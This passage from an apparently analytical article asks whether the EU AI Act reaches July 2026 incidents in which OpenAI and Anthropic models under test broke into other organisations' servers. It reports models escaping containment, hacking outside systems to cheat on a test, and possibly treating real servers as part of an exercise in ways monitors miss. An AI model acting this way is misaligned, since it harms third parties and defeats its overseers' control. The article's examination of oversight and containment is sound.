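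Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions, but the Commission would struggle to call the break-ins such a test, even though an agent was inside another company's servers. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, describes real-world testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval, whereas nobody planned or approved the break-ins.

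### The argument that the Act applies

The anonymous official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official considers the Act enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good reason to want such a rule, but the Act doesn't contain one. The exemption for testing ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and neither event depends on whether the model causes harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which requires the company to supply it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company whose model breaks into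 a server has not supplied the model to anyone. Scannell also calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that the company has put an escaped agent into service.

#### Duties across a model's life

The Commission has a better argument in the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, so both are clearly within the Act's scope. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on a large amount of data, and every later version the provider develops from that run counts as the same model. The Act also requires some providers to notify the Commission before training ends, so the Act can't exempt everything that happens before release.

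But the phrase about a model's entire lifecycle is in a recital. Pistillo cites EU case law under which a recital cannot override an article, so this one cannot cancel Article 2(8). The guidelines are not binding either, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The provisions are consistent if the duties begin when a model reaches the market but also cover how the provider managed its risks beforehand. A company that tested a model carelessly in July and released it in October would then have to answer for the July tests. If the company never released the model, it would have no duties under Article 55. This would be strange, because a company could keep its most dangerous model outside the Act by deciding it was too dangerous to sell.

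#### The Code's rules on development

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, which explicitly covers development. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company's Framework to take into account the models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. Signatories run lighter tests at set points, for example when a model gains new tools or permissions.

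The Code also requires a company to reassess its Framework after a serious incident or near miss that suggests its models' risks may be unacceptable. The incident can involve a similar model from another company. OpenAI's breach could therefore have obliged Anthropic to review its own precautions, and vice versa.

The Code is voluntary, so it can't extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts. But the AI Office can ask both companies for their reassessments. A company that made no reassessment after its model hacked an outside organisation would struggle to argue that it manages risk continuously.

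#### Models already on the market

The companies' position is weakest if the tested models were already available in the EU, because Article 2(8) covers only tests done before then. The Next Web called Sol OpenAI's flagship, which suggests that customers could already use it, but Euronews reported that both incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. The AI Office can settle the question by asking for release dates and training records.

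It also needs to know how each tested model relates to those on sale. The two readings of the Act would treat the possible cases as follows:

| Model under test | Narrow reading of the Act | Broad reading of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The version customers already use | Covered | Covered |
| A new version from the same pre-training run as a model on the market | Exempt until the company releases this version | Covered as the same model |
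| A model from a new pre-training run that the company later releases | Exempt until release | Covered from release, including how the company managed risk during development; earlier if the model escapes and affects the EU market |
| A model from a new pre-training run that the company never releases | Exempt | Covered only if it escapes and affects the EU market |

A company's own use of a model can also count as placing it on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does if the company uses the model for work that is essential to serving its customers or that affects people's rights in the EU.

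Pistillo adds that companies usually combine their best models with tools and permissions before using them internally, which turns the models into AI systems. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The European Commission confirms on its AI Act help page that the rules for models and systems also apply to AI agents.

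But a company puts a system into service for its own use only if it uses the system in the EU for its intended purpose. A cybersecurity test on servers in California would probably meet neither condition, and even Pistillo thinks testing before internal use is arguably outside the Act. The argument would help the Commission only if the company was also using the same model for regular work at the time, such as writing code for a product sold in Europe.

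### The safest case for the Commission

Another difficulty is that when the incidents happened in July 2026, the duties in Article 55 already applied but the article on fines did not. The companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for anything they did before 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case over failings that continued after that date, which may be one reason it asked what the companies had changed.

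Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To win that case, the Commission would have to overcome the exemption in Article 2(8). It would probably do better to focus on models that customers can use. For example, a company might learn in July that its model would break into other systems to cheat on a test, and still be selling a closely related model in September without having updated its risk assessment. The Commission could pursue that failure without asking a court to decide whether the July test was exempt.

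A company can also be punished just for giving a misleading answer, as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web. A company that considers its tests exempt therefore still has to describe them correctly if it answers.

Other laws may cover the tests if the Act does not. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The US Federal Trade Commission has also demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, according to Axios.

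### Checking containment

The safeguards that failed in these incidents were mainly outside the models themselves. A model's willingness to cheat comes from its training, and behavioural tests can measure it. But developers often switch off refusals and filters when they test how well a model can hack, which leaves the closed environment and its monitoring as the main protection.

Examiners can check much of this without interpreting the model's weights. They can look at which outside systems the test environment can reach and which passwords it contains, and ask who has the authority to stop a test. They can also run a harmless program that tries to connect to the internet and measure how long it takes someone to notice. Passing these checks does not prove that the environment is secure, because a capable model may still find a route out that nobody knew about.

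Whether the Commission can demand such a check depends on how the legal dispute is resolved. It can order access to a model and its hosting infrastructure, but under the narrow reading of the Act, this power would not cover an unreleased model or its test environment. The AI Office could then inspect the filters on a released product but would need the company's consent to inspect the environment where the next model is being tested.

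The Commission's own experts will need good containment too. If they order a provider to remove a model's constraints and then test its hacking skills, they recreate the conditions in which the summer incidents happened.

In both summer cases, the Commission learned of the failures from the companies. According to Euronews, experts on the scientific panel worry that many other incidents go unreported, and a company with poor monitoring may not know about its own incidents.

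The AI Office can estimate how many incidents a company has missed if the company searched for them in two independent ways. Suppose an automated monitor found six incidents, and a manual review of the logs found five, three of which the monitor had also found. The review caught half of the monitor's six incidents, so it probably caught about half of all incidents, which makes the estimated total

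6 × 5 / 3 = 10

The two searches found eight different incidents, so about two remain undiscovered. More than two have probably been missed, because an incident that leaves few traces can escape both searches. The Office should also ask how the company learned of each incident. If most of the reports came from the victims, the company's monitoring is not working well.

Monitoring may also become harder, which is why the last of the November questions matters. A model that recognises a test might treat a real company's servers as part of the exercise, and its written reasoning would then contain no sign of intent to attack anyone.
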